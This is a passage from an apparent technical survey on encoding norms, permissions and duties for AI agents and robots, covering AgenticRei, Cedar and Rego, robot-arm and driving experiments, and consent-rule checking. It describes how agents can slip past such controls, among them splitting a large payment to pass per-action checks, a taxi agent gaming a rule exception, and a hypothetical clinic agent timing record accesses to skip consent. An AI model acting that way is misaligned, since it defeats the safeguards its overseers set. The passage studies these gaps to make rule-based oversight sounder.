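| Small | No | Permit; no report | Refuse, because no permission applies |

The only permission to make payments requires treasury approval, whatever the amount. If the agent tries to pay £40 for stationery without approval, no permission matches and the verdict is "default deny". If the treasury approves the purchase, the agent may pay but must report the payment to FinCEN. The description never explicitly says that the agent may make small payments on its own, but the threshold for autonomous payments would have little purpose otherwise.

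The rules need several more conditions to match the description:

| Rule | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Permission with treasury approval | A condition that the payment is high-value |
| Permission for ordinary payments | The whole rule, with a condition that the payment is ordinary |
| Duty to report, attached to both permissions | A condition that the payment exceeds the reporting threshold |
| Dispensation from reporting | A link between the exempt person and this payment |

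The export policy in the same paper does include the condition missing from the first row. Its permission requires both the credential and a regulated dataset.

The actual reporting duty is narrower still. eCFR's *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* requires a financial institution to report transactions "in currency of more than $10,000". Currency here means cash, so an agent that made only electronic transfers would never have to file this report. The duty belongs on both permissions because the firm might let its agent make payments well above $10,000 without approval.

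The new permission for ordinary payments should apply only to payments labelled as ordinary, so that the agent refuses a large payment that nobody has labelled. If the firm instead permitted all payments and let the prohibition override this for high-value ones, the unlabelled payment would go through.

The listing does not include the amount that makes a payment "high-value" either. "High-value" is a class that the component building the triple assigns to a payment, so the limit must be in the ontology or in that component's code. If it is in the code, a programmer could raise it without changing the policy, which is the authority creep that the policy was meant to prevent. AgenticRei also checks one action at a time, so an agent could split a large payment into several small ones, and each would pass the repaired rules.

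When the agent refuses to pay for the stationery, the program has applied its rules correctly. An auditor could confirm this from AgenticRei's log, which records the rule that matched and a fingerprint of the policy files in force. The log doesn't record the values behind the decision, so the auditor couldn't fully replay it. The log also can't show whether the rule expresses what the firm meant, because a refusal under a mistaken rule is recorded like any other. Whether the agent later files a report it owes is a separate question. De Vos and colleagues similarly distinguish validation, which is checking whether a policy represents what people need, from compliance, which is checking whether agents' actual behaviour deviates from it.

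### What Rego and Cedar offer instead

Two widely used policy languages are Rego, which belongs to the open-source engine Open Policy Agent, and Cedar, which AWS developed. Joshi and colleagues call such languages "flat" because they decide only whether to allow an action, and argue that they lack four things:

- duties that arise from permitted actions
- named priorities between rules
- reasoning over class hierarchies
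- a way for the policy itself to state whose credentials count

The objection about duties is the strongest. Neither language has a construct for them, so an author who wants to impose a duty has to write a separate rule that checks for, say, an earlier log entry. XACML, an older standard, can attach obligations to a decision as instructions for the enforcing program, but according to Joshi and colleagues it doesn't track whether anyone carries them out.

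The term "flat" fits Rego less well. Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy* explains that a decision can be any structured data, so a Rego policy could return "permit" along with a list of duties, though another program would still have to track them. Rego authors can also set their own priorities. Open Policy Agent's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that "allow" and "deny" have no built-in meaning and that the author controls which takes precedence.

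When rules conflict in Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission. If the clinic wrote the unconscious patient's refusal as a prohibition, the agent would leave her record closed, even though the managers never decided that her refusal should outweigh the emergency. To let the emergency take priority, they would have to add an "unless" clause to the prohibition. Such clauses work better in Cedar than in a strict ontology, because Cedar checks each condition against the data for one request and does not need proof that every possible exception is absent.

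Cedar can also do some of what class hierarchies do. A policy can name a group, and it then applies to everything in that group and its subgroups (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). A clinic could put all its prescriptions and test results in a group for health information. The clinic's software would have to maintain the groups, whereas an OWL reasoner can derive some memberships from definitions.

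Cedar's designers limited what its policies can express so that programs could analyse them mathematically. They used the proof assistant Lean to prove that Cedar denies requests by default and that prohibitions always override permissions. An analysis tool can also compare two sets of policies and either prove that they allow the same requests or produce a request on which they differ. In tests, this kind of analysis took about 75 milliseconds on average. Cutler and colleagues think a similar tool for Rego would be difficult to build, because Rego is based on Datalog and no algorithm can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei currently lacks this kind of analysis.

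Cedar is also fast. In two of the test applications, a typical decision took between 4 and 11 microseconds. These times exclude fetching the data and passing requests between programs, so they aren't directly comparable with AgenticRei's 10 milliseconds.

Companies can already use Cedar to control agents. In March, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks agents' tool calls against Cedar policies. Staff can describe a policy in English, and a language model translates it into Cedar. According to AWS, the service then looks for rules that can never apply, rules that allow everything and rules that conflict. In one of its examples, a permission allows refunds below $100 to gold customers, and a prohibition blocks refunds below $500 to the same customers. Since the prohibition overrides the permission, gold customers get no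 refunds. The service also hides any tool that the agent could never have permission to use.

These checks would probably not have caught the mistakes in the payments policy. A rule that requires approval for every payment is neither impossible nor contradictory, and some firms might want it. If someone wrote both the printed and the repaired policies in Cedar and compared them, the tool could give an unapproved small payment as an example of a request that only the repaired version allows. But they would have to suspect a problem before they thought to write the repaired version.

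Cedar also handles errors differently from AgenticRei. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error. Suppose a prohibition reads a field that records whether the patient has refused, but her file lacks that field. The prohibition causes an error, so Cedar ignores it, and the emergency permission lets the agent open the record. Cedar's optional validator can catch this in advance. If the clinic declares that the field may be missing, the validator rejects any policy that reads it without first checking that it exists.

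### Whether the agent does its duty

AgenticRei can guarantee that it registers a duty, but not that the agent fulfils it. The duty reaches the agent only as text in the result of its action, after the software has been installed or the payment made. The language model then has to act on that text, but it may lose track of the duty, misinterpret it or follow someone else's instructions instead. Default deny can't prevent the agent from neglecting a duty.

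AgenticRei therefore gives each duty a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it. In the payments listing, the 15-day deadline appears only in a comment for human readers, so the program would have to get it from somewhere else. Someone also has to decide what counts as proof that the agent did its duty. In the original Rei, a monitoring service reports completed actions to the policy engine, and the engine infers which duties remain. Joshi and colleagues plan to use signed receipts instead. FinCEN, for example, could confirm that it received a report, and an auditor could then list every duty from the past month with its deadline and receipt. A receipt would prove that the agent filed something on time, but not that the report was accurate.

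The clinic can avoid the problem for its logging duty. Every tool call already passes through a program that records its decisions, so that program can write the log entry before it opens the record. This would also cover emergency accesses, even if no one had attached a duty to that permission. A report to the privacy officer is harder to automate if it has to explain why the agent treated the case as an emergency. The agent would have to write that explanation, and the privacy officer would have to judge whether it was true.

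## Applying the rules to robots and vehicles

When the clinic's agent asks to open a record, the request already names the agent, the action and the record. A robot's software has to work out from camera images where things are before it can apply any rule. It also has to turn a conclusion such as "keep out of that area" into limits on the robot's movements. Either step can go wrong even if the reasoning between them is correct.

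*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, by Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, measures how much each step matters for a simulated robot arm.

### A cube and a forbidden cell

The arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a 3×3 grid of cells, each 13.3 cm wide. The cube starts in an outer cell and has to reach the opposite one, so the direct route crosses the centre cell, which is normally off limits. There are eight such tasks, and Waldner and colleagues ran each in 50 variations, giving 400 runs per type of agent.

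The rules, written in Defeasible Deontic Logic, let the cube earn an exception by checking in first, much as a visitor might scan a key card. A coloured sign shows whether it has done so:

| Situation | What the rules say |
|---|---|
| No exception applies | The cube must stay out of the centre |
| The sign is yellow | The cube must first go to a yellow cell |
| The cube reaches a yellow cell without having crossed the centre | The sign turns green, and the cube may enter the centre |
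| The cube reaches a yellow cell after crossing the centre | The sign turns red, and the cube must stop |
| The cube is in the centre illegally | It must leave for the nearest legal cell |

The red sign is encoded in a roundabout way. Under one rule, a red sign means the cube ought to be in the centre, which conflicts with the ban on being there. In this version of the logic, the conflict leaves the cube permitted both to be in the centre and to stay out. Under another rule, the cube must not move whenever both are permitted. Someone who read only the first rule would think that a red sign orders the cube into the forbidden cell. The encoding also depends on what counts as a permission. If everything not forbidden were permitted, a green sign would stop the cube too, because nothing forbids staying out of the centre.

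To choose a push, the planner generates many candidate plans of up to three pushes. A world model, a neural network trained to predict the effects of actions, predicts the result of each push. A smaller network, a probe, reads the cube's position from that prediction, and the software flags the push if the position is illegal. The arm carries out the first push of the chosen plan, and then the planner plans again.

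The agents differ in how they treat flagged pushes. The "realistic" agent ignores the flags and picks the plan that ends nearest the goal. The "social" agent discards every flagged push. The "deviant" agent counts the cube as 6.7 cm (half a cell) further from the goal for each flagged push, so it breaks the law when the shortcut saves more than that.

| Agent | Reached the goal | Kept the law |
|---|---|---|
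| Realistic (no legislation) | 99.8% | about 11% |
| Deviant (penalty) | 95.8% | about 45% |
| Social (law-following) | 66.2% | 64.7% |

The law-following agent obeyed the law 5.9 times as often as the agent without legislation. It reached the goal less often, largely because a violation can turn the sign red, and the agent then stops as ordered. When it could have moved the cube into the centre, it did so in 7.4% of decisions while the ban applied and 53.5% under a green sign.

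In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule partway through each run. The sign turned white, and the cube had to return to its starting cell. In 152 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the centre at that moment, and in 112 of these a green sign had permitted it to be there, so the new rule put many cubes in violation although they had done nothing wrong. Because they had a duty to leave the centre, 114 of the 152 cubes were back in a legal cell by the next step, and 329 of the 400 eventually returned to their starting cells. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) also let people change the rules during use, but for a dialogue agent that doesn't have to locate anything with a camera.

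### When perception supplies false facts

The law-following agent discards every push it predicts will break the law, yet it broke the law in more than a third of its runs. To find out why, Waldner and colleagues gave an otherwise identical agent the cube's true position from the simulator, and that agent obeyed the law in 93% of runs. They attribute the difference of 28.3 percentage points to errors in perception and prediction, which they call the grounding isomorphism gap.

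The predicted position was off by 3.1 cm on average, which matters because a 9 cm cube centered in a 13.3 cm cell has only about 2 cm to spare on each side. In the worst 1% of cases, the error was at least 19 cm, more than the width of a cell. The reasoner then applies the rules correctly but to the wrong position, so it judges a push legal based on a place where the cube will not end up.

False facts can also create duties. The duty to leave the centre took effect 129 times for the law-following agent, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. The agent then interrupted its task to correct a violation that had not happened. A compliance rate doesn't count these interruptions, because a needless repair breaks no rule. Similarly, if the clinic's software misread a consent form, the privacy officer would receive a report about an access the patient had consented to.

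A safety margin helped considerably. When the agent treated the cube as extending 4 cm further in every direction, it obeyed the law in 88.7% of runs and also reached the goal more often. But a margin large enough for the worst errors, 19 cm, would not work because the enlarged cube could not fit anywhere on the grid without overlapping the centre. Waldner and colleagues suggest that future work estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

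The clinic could not copy this solution directly. Keeping the cube further from the centre at most lengthens the route, so it is clear which way to err. If the clinic's agent is unsure whether there is an emergency, denying access may keep a doctor from seeing an unconscious patient's allergies, while granting it may expose a record without good reason.

The system logs every decision with the rule that applied and the facts behind it. In the simulator, Waldner and colleagues could compare these facts with the true state to tell perception errors from reasoning errors. The log also shows that the ban on the centre held in 91.1% of the steps where it was in force. Because a single bad step makes the whole run illegal, a compliance figure needs a stated unit, such as steps or runs. The legal reasoning was fast enough, taking 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds per push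 for the planner.

### What "not in the centre" means for a cube

Suppose perception is perfect and the reasoner concludes that the cube must not be in the centre cell. An engineer still has to decide whether this applies to the cube's midpoint or to all of it, and whether it applies throughout each push or only when the cube is at rest. Waldner and colleagues call this the ontological isomorphism gap. They measured it by rescoring the same runs under four readings of the ban:

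| What must stay out of the centre | Social | Deviant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, at rest | 97.8% | 68.0% | 35.2% |
| Midpoint, along the whole path | 94.8% | 55.7% | 13.8% |
| Whole cube, at rest | 83.3% | 49.7% | 13.0% |
| Whole cube, along the whole path | 65.5% | 44.8% | 11.3% |

For the law-following agent, the choice of reading changes the result by up to 32.3 percentage points, more than perception errors do. The main experiment used the reading in the bottom row. That row's 65.5% differs slightly from the earlier 64.7% because the table covers only this one rule.

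The agents rank in the same order under every reading, so the choice of reading does not affect the conclusion that legislation helps, though it does affect claims such as "this robot keeps the law 95% of the time". The table shows only how the readings affect scoring; an agent that had planned under a looser reading would have moved differently.

The right reading depends on why the rule exists. If the centre cell has wet paint on it, no part of the cube may touch it at any time. If the cell only has to be free between pushes, crossing it does no harm. The words "not in cell 4" don't give the reason, and the person drafting the rule may never realise that an engineer will need it. Waldner and colleagues recommend supplying each rule with the physical definition its drafters had in mind, so that an auditor can check the engineer's choice.

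Software agents have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the clinic's agent runs a search that returns a list of names and diagnoses, the managers have to decide whether the agent has "opened" those patients' records.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 driving rules and the condition that breaks each one. For example, a car breaks the rule on sideways acceleration when it exceeds 3 metres per second squared. Two of the rules, on turn signals and lane choice, are placeholders that a car can never break, so perfect compliance with them doesn't show that the car signals or chooses lanes correctly.

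### Highway Code rules as training feedback

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, used formal rules to train a driving model instead of checking each action as the car drives. The model takes a camera image, data about the car and a navigation instruction, and produces steering and throttle commands. It first learned to imitate an automated driver from about 20,000 images made in CARLA, a driving simulator. It then practised with feedback from three rules based on the UK Highway Code:

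- **Safe speed:** the car must stay below the lowest of four limits, set for the road layout, other road users, the weather and visibility.
- **Following distance:** the car must keep a basic stopping distance, multiplied by the largest of several factors for conditions such as traffic and visibility.
- **Priority:** the car must begin to slow down when it has to give way, for example to a pedestrian at a zebra crossing.

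A separate vision model turns each image into facts such as "the road is wet", and a reasoner works out which rules apply. The software then predicts where each candidate action would take the car. For each applicable rule, the action scores plus one if it satisfies the rule and minus one if it breaks it. The reward is mainly the average of these scores, minus a penalty for departing from the automated driver's action.

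These formulas involve choices that the Highway Code leaves open. Only the largest factor counts, so a car in both heavy traffic and fog needs just the distance that the worse condition requires. The priority rule tests whether the car starts to slow down, which is easier to calculate than whether the pedestrian gets across safely.

On about 3,600 test images, the best training method raised the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%. The scores for each rule, from −1 (always broken) to +1 (always satisfied), are more informative:

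| Rule | Imitation only | With rule feedback (best method) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | about 0.80 |
| Priority | −1.0 | 1.0 |

Before rule feedback, the model never slowed down when it had to give way, yet its overall pass rate was 92.9%. The priority rule must have applied in only a small share of the checks, so the average hid the fact that the model always failed what may be the most important check. The model had also learned bad habits from the automated driver. On icy roads, it drove at a safe speed only 43.6% of the time before rule feedback and 100% of the time afterward. Following distance improved little, and Dagda and colleagues suggest this is because it depends on what other vehicles do.

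Perception errors are harder to detect here than in the cube experiment because the scores depend on the facts the vision model extracts. If the model misses a pedestrian, the priority rule doesn't apply, and the test records no violation. Waldner and colleagues scored their runs against the simulator's true positions, so the same kind of mistake counted against the agent.

### A taxi that waits for the evening

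In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) also trains an agent with rules, but these rules have exceptions, and exceptions to the exceptions. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent in this paper is a taxi on a 10×10 grid that must pick up a passenger and drive to a building. The rules forbid it from driving on the pavement, speeding, or stopping on the road.

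A program called the judge decides after each action whether the taxi has broken a rule. It combines arguments from a taxi company and the police. For example, the ban on stopping doesn't apply to a working taxi unless there is a parking space nearby. A ban remains in force unless an argument against it survives all the counter-arguments.

The taxi learns two numbers for each action, the violations it can expect and the reward it can expect. It first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, and then picks the one with the highest reward. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a customer is waiting near a parking space and the speed limit is 50 km/h:

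| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. If it only subtracted a penalty for each violation, as the deviant arm does, a large enough reward could always outweigh the penalty. The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) reports that an earlier method for teaching norms set such weights by trial and error.

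After 2 million training steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, the taxi earned a reward of 77 out of a possible 79. In a second version, it earned the maximum of 140.5 without breaking any rule, but in a way that nobody intended. It learned to wait until evening before picking up the passenger so that it could drive fast. Waiting before the pick-up carried no penalty in that version, and the taxi was allowed to speed in the evening if it had a passenger, because the passenger was then presumed to be late.

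Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The judge was right to find no violation, because the exception did apply. Whoever wrote the exception had pictured a passenger who happened to be late, not a taxi that would create the conditions for it. An agent could exploit the clinic's statement that opening an unconscious patient's record counts as an emergency access in the same way. If it were rewarded for finishing quickly, it could learn to put off routine accesses until the patient is under anaesthetic, when it no longer has to ask for consent.

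The choice between training rules into an agent and checking them during use depends partly on foresight. Alcaraz argues that a filter that only removes illegal actions can let an agent choose a legal one that makes a later violation unavoidable. A trained agent can learn to anticipate that violation. The objection partly applies to the law-following arm, which looks at most three pushes ahead. However, Waldner and colleagues could add a rule during a run. Alcaraz's taxi can learn to respond when an operator switches a known rule on or off, but it would need more training to follow a new one.

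### From simulation to the road

Simulation lets researchers repeat a situation exactly and compare an agent's beliefs with the truth, but it is much less informative about how often a real robot would obey the law. In Waldner and colleagues' simulation, the cube couldn't rotate as a real one would, and the sign changed colour according to the cube's true history, so a perception error could not trigger the wrong colour. They expect new problems on a physical robot.

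The driving results are further from practice in that Dagda and colleagues tested the model's predictions on recorded images, so the car never had to deal with the consequences of its own earlier mistakes. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) does let the simulated car act on its decisions, in 5,800 scenes with rules for 34 traffic signs. It finds that driving systems that do well on standard measures, such as avoiding collisions and reaching the destination, can still be poor at obeying traffic rules.

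The evidence closest to real traffic comes from Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*. They divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and linked each one to an ontology-like hierarchy of 227 road features and conditions, so a rule about intersections also covers T-intersections. They then used the provisions to monitor 20 automated driving systems in a national competition, where the vehicles drove on real roads among computer-generated traffic. Of the systems, 85% crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way properly, for instance to emergency vehicles or pedestrians at crossings.

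Jian and colleagues designed the 15 test scenarios to provoke violations, so those figures are not violation rates for everyday driving. The monitor only observed the vehicles, so the test also doesn't show whether formal rules make them more law-abiding. Experts confirmed the violations it reported, which suggests that such monitoring can work outside a simulator. However, the monitor received the positions of the other road users directly from the software that generated them. On an ordinary street, it would have to detect other road users with sensors, and its results would be subject to the same perception errors as the robot arm's.

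## Testing whether the rules say what was meant

A robot's planner or a policy engine applies whatever rules its authors wrote, mistakes included. The authors therefore have to compare what the rules entail with what they meant, as the refused payment for stationery showed. They can reasonably call a rule set finished when four things are true:

1. Every class that a rule mentions can have members.
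2. A list of test questions, written before the rules, gets the agreed answers.
3. Someone has looked at every answer that changed since the last version and accepted the change.
4. The important conclusions follow from the statements the authors expected.

### Classes that have become impossible

Two conflicting defaults about reporting emptied the class of emergency accesses under rational closure, and a duty and a permission can do the same. Suppose the privacy officer and the doctor each add a line in the notation of Casini and colleagues:

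- EmergencyAccess ⊏~N Reported
- EmergencyAccess ⊏~P ¬Reported

The duty requires all the most compliant emergency accesses to be reported, and the permission requires at least one of them to be unreported. Both can hold only if there are no emergency accesses, so from a disagreement between two colleagues the reasoner derives a factual claim, EmergencyAccess ⊑ ⊥. If the knowledge base also states that opening an unconscious patient's record counts as an emergency access, the reasoner also derives that nobody ever opens such a record.

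Rules can pass a consistency check even when they don't express what their writer meant, as with the empty class of PhD students. Test questions can also mislead, because any statement about all members of an empty class is trivially true, so the class appears to have every duty and every permission.

The duty and the permission would not contradict each other if they applied to different classes. For example, "emergency accesses may lack consent" is an exception to the rule "accesses ought to have consent". Using the wrong class name, such as "accesses" instead of "emergency accesses" in the permission, can therefore turn an exception into a contradiction.

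Ontology editors usually list the named classes that have become empty. Authors should also test unnamed conditions, such as Access ⊓ ¬Consented. A strict consent rule, for example, empties that condition but leaves both named classes with members.

### Questions with agreed answers

Ontology developers use competency questions, which a finished knowledge base should be able to answer. *Discerning and Characterising Types of Competency Questions for Ontologies* (2024) collects 438 of them and distinguishes five types, including questions that set an ontology's scope and questions that validate it. *Ontohub* (2016) describes how to use them in a loop, much as programmers write tests before code. Developers describe a scenario and the questions it raises, formalise both, and develop the ontology. A theorem prover then checks whether the expected answers follow, and the developers revise until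 they all do.

Writing the questions first can expose gaps in the vocabulary, such as the clinic's missing class for refusals. It also makes the managers commit to an answer before they see the reasoner's output, which matters because people's intuitions about defaults often differ from what follows logically.

The table below lists eight questions for the clinic's agent. The entailed answers come from applying Casini and colleagues' procedures by hand to the clinic's duties about consent, logging and reporting, before and after the managers add the permission to go without consent in an emergency. "Other" accesses are those outside emergencies.

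| Case and question | Agreed answer | Before the permission | After the permission | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access at night: ought it to be logged? | Yes | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| Emergency access: may it lack consent? | Yes | No | Yes | The permission itself |
| Emergency access: ought it to be logged? | Yes | Yes | No | Restate the logging duty for emergencies |
| Other access without consent: ought it to be logged? | Yes | No | No | Restate the logging duty for accesses without consent |
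| Other access without a log entry: ought it to have consent? | Yes | No | No | The same restatement |
| Access with neither consent nor a report: ought it to be logged? | Yes | No | No | Restate the logging duty for this case too |
| Emergency access without consent: ought it to be reported? | Disputed | Yes | Yes | The managers must decide |
| Any access: ought it not to be an emergency access? | No | No | Yes | See below |

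Of the seven questions with an agreed answer, the knowledge base gets four wrong before the managers add the permission and five wrong afterwards. One restatement corrects two rows, because "without consent, log it" and "without a log entry, have consent" both rule out access with neither consent nor a log entry.

The obvious repair for the last row is to add a permission for accesses to be emergency accesses (Access ⊏~P EmergencyAccess). With this addition, the statements can all hold only if there are no accesses at all. The new permission requires some of the most compliant accesses to be emergencies. All the most compliant accesses have consent, so the most compliant emergency accesses would all have it too. But the permission for emergency accesses to lack consent requires at least one of these to lack it.

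Once Access is empty, the reasoner answers "yes" to all eight questions. The six questions whose agreed answer is "yes" now pass, including three that had failed both before and after the emergency permission. A clinic that checked only its score would think the new permission had made the rules nearly correct. The search for impossible classes therefore comes first, and the list needs more questions whose right answer is "no", such as whether emergency accesses may go unlogged. The last row needs a different semantics, such as Parent's.

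### Comparing answers after every edit

With defaults and duties, adding a rule can remove an earlier conclusion, so a question that got the right answer before may now get the wrong one. The emergency permission changed three of the eight answers in the table. The managers wanted the change about consent, but they didn't expect the changes about logging and emergencies in general. They would have seen all three if they had rerun the whole list and compared the answers, but a test of the new permission alone would have passed.

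The comparison is useful even where nobody has agreed on an answer. If a later edit reverses the answer about reporting emergency accesses, the doctor and the privacy officer should both hear about it.

A program could also generate questions by asking whether each duty still applies to each class and under each condition in the rules. This would have revealed the lost logging duty without anyone thinking to ask about it. But the number of questions grows quickly with the number of conditions, and someone has to read the differences. For simpler rules, Cedar's analysis tool goes further and can compare two policies over every possible request.

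### The statements behind a conclusion

When an answer is wrong, the people who wrote the rules have to find the statement to change. For an ordinary ontology, a reasoner can produce a justification, which is a set of statements that together entail the conclusion but no longer do if any one is removed. People can't find these statements in a large knowledge base just by reading it. For example, the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT has more than 500,000 axioms, according to Imrie's *Justifications for KLM-style defeasible reasoning*.

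Defaults make justifications harder to define. Suppose the clinic expects accesses to have consent, emergency accesses to lack it, and emergency accesses for awake patients to have it. The reasoner concludes that emergency accesses for awake patients typically have consent. If we ignore the ranks, both the default about awake patients and the general default about accesses count as justifications for this conclusion. The general default is wrong as a justification because the default about emergencies overrides it.

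Chama, Wang and colleagues solve this for rational closure in *Defeasible Justification for KLM-Style Logic*. Their algorithm first drops the defaults that rational closure would drop for the class in question, then looks for minimal sets among the remaining statements. In the clinic's example, it returns only the default about awake patients.

Imrie points out that deleting statements to see what happens can mislead. If the managers delete the default about awake patients, the conclusion disappears. If they then delete the default about emergencies too, the conclusion comes back, this time because of the general default.

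A justification can also omit a statement that the conclusion depends on. Under the clinic's earlier defaults, accesses typically have consent and a log entry, but emergency accesses typically lack consent. It follows that emergency accesses without a log entry typically lack consent, and the algorithm gives the emergency default as the whole justification. But the conclusion no longer follows if the managers delete the general default about consent. The emergency default ranked higher because it conflicted with that general default. Without the conflict, it has the same rank as the logging default, and the reasoner drops both for an access that has no log entry.

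Imrie calls a justification like this one weak. A strong justification is a minimal set of statements that still supports the conclusion no matter which other statements from the knowledge base are added. In this example, the strong justification contains both defaults about consent. Anyone who plans to delete a statement needs the strong kind, which is harder to compute.

Neither kind explains a missing conclusion, and the clinic's worst fault was a missing duty. To understand why the duty is missing, the managers need to see which rules the program dropped and why. Chama and colleagues built a tool that displays the ranks next to the justifications, which would help, but it works only for propositional logic. They name a plug-in for the Protégé editor as the next step.

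### "Unless" rules for care robots

Much of the practical evidence on checking rules with exceptions comes from work on SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements for a machine. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes each as a default rule that may have hedge clauses, which specify when a different response should replace the usual one. Unlike exceptions under rational closure, these don't affect unrelated rules, because each belongs to a single rule. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows how to translate the rules into classical logic so that ordinary software can check them for consistency.

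Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, work through an example with a home-care robot. Two of its rules are roughly these:

- When a smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

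If someone falls and refuses help, and a smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call within the next two minutes and must not call for the next three. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict but also most of the protection for people who refuse help. Two minutes after a fall, with no fire, the new rule no longer stops the robot from calling against the person's wishes. Comparing answers before and after the edit would alert the rule's writer to this.

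Another check found that the robot could never call help for an unconscious person, who can't assent. The condition "does not assent" covers both refusal and silence, as ¬Consented does at the clinic. Calinescu and colleagues limit the ban on calling without assent to people who respond, so the robot needs a way to find out whether someone is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?"

Conflicts can also arise when consent changes during a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that is monitoring a patient outdoors when a new consent profile takes effect and forbids the tracking. Continuing would violate the profile, and stopping would defeat the monitoring goal, so the controller is stuck. The clinic should ask what its agent does if a patient withdraws consent while her record is open.

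Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, tested a checker on nine systems, including care robots, a hospital triage system and a drone that detects tree disease. Eight people, among them a lawyer, an ethicist and a psychologist, had written 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The checker looks for five kinds of problem, which *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) defines:

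| Problem | Meaning | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a violation | 0 |
| Situational conflict | Triggering the rule leads to a violation in some situation | 20 |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule would allow nothing new | 8 |
| Over-restriction | The rules make some desired behaviour impossible | 2 |
| Insufficiency | The rules still allow some undesired behaviour | 38 |

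The manual review had probably removed any rules that could never work. It missed the situational conflicts, which are harder to see. Each depended on the values of two or three of a system's 20 to 33 measures, such as whether the patient is dressed. The checker took less than a minute per system. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts before checking for over-restriction and insufficiency, because conflicting rules can distort those results, much as an empty class distorts the clinic's answers.

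About 60% of the changes people made in response added a rule and 10% removed one, so rule sets tend to grow as people repair them. The rule writers were co-authors of the study, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who built the checker. The study had no control group, so it shows that manual review leaves problems behind but not how much better the final rules were.

Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, tested whether people can act on a checker's results. The raw output is a sequence of events and clock ticks. Two small groups with expertise in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to fix planted faults. Working by hand, each group fixed two of four. When a language model explained the output and suggested changes, each fixed all four, one in 12.5 minutes and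 the other in the full 25. Both groups did the assisted task first, so tiredness may have contributed to the difference, and two groups are too few to show the size of the benefit. The study measured whether the conflicts were gone, but not whether the new rules still expressed what the experts wanted.

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) consider a robot that opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, and even then opens them if the user is highly distressed. They argue that "unless" is ambiguous and rewrite the rule with "if", "then" and "else". As printed, the new version leaves out the request, so taken literally it has the robot open the curtains whenever the user is dressed. A test in which nobody has asked for anything would catch this.

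### Cases nobody thought of

A checker searches all the situations that the vocabulary can describe, so it can find a conflict that nobody foresaw, but it can't find a kind of harm that nobody has specified. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the checks for insufficiency relied on a list of undesired behaviours that people had written. The people involved dismissed six of the resulting warnings as spurious, and some needed long discussion, for example about whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect their own health sensors. The clinic's eight questions have the same limit, since none of them concerns a patient who signed a consent form under pressure from a relative.

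Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way to tell when a set of rules and exceptions is sufficient, and they call for formal criteria for when to stop. They would halt the project if the people affected can't agree on the requirements, and they consider halting a good outcome because it keeps a harmful system out of use.

That seems too strict for the clinic's dispute about reporting, since the managers could require reports for now and revisit the decision after a few months. It is more persuasive for the patient who refused in writing, because a wrong answer can lead to a death or override a considered refusal. In either case, the test table should record who chose the answer and who disagreed, so that later readers don't assume the question is settled because the test passed.
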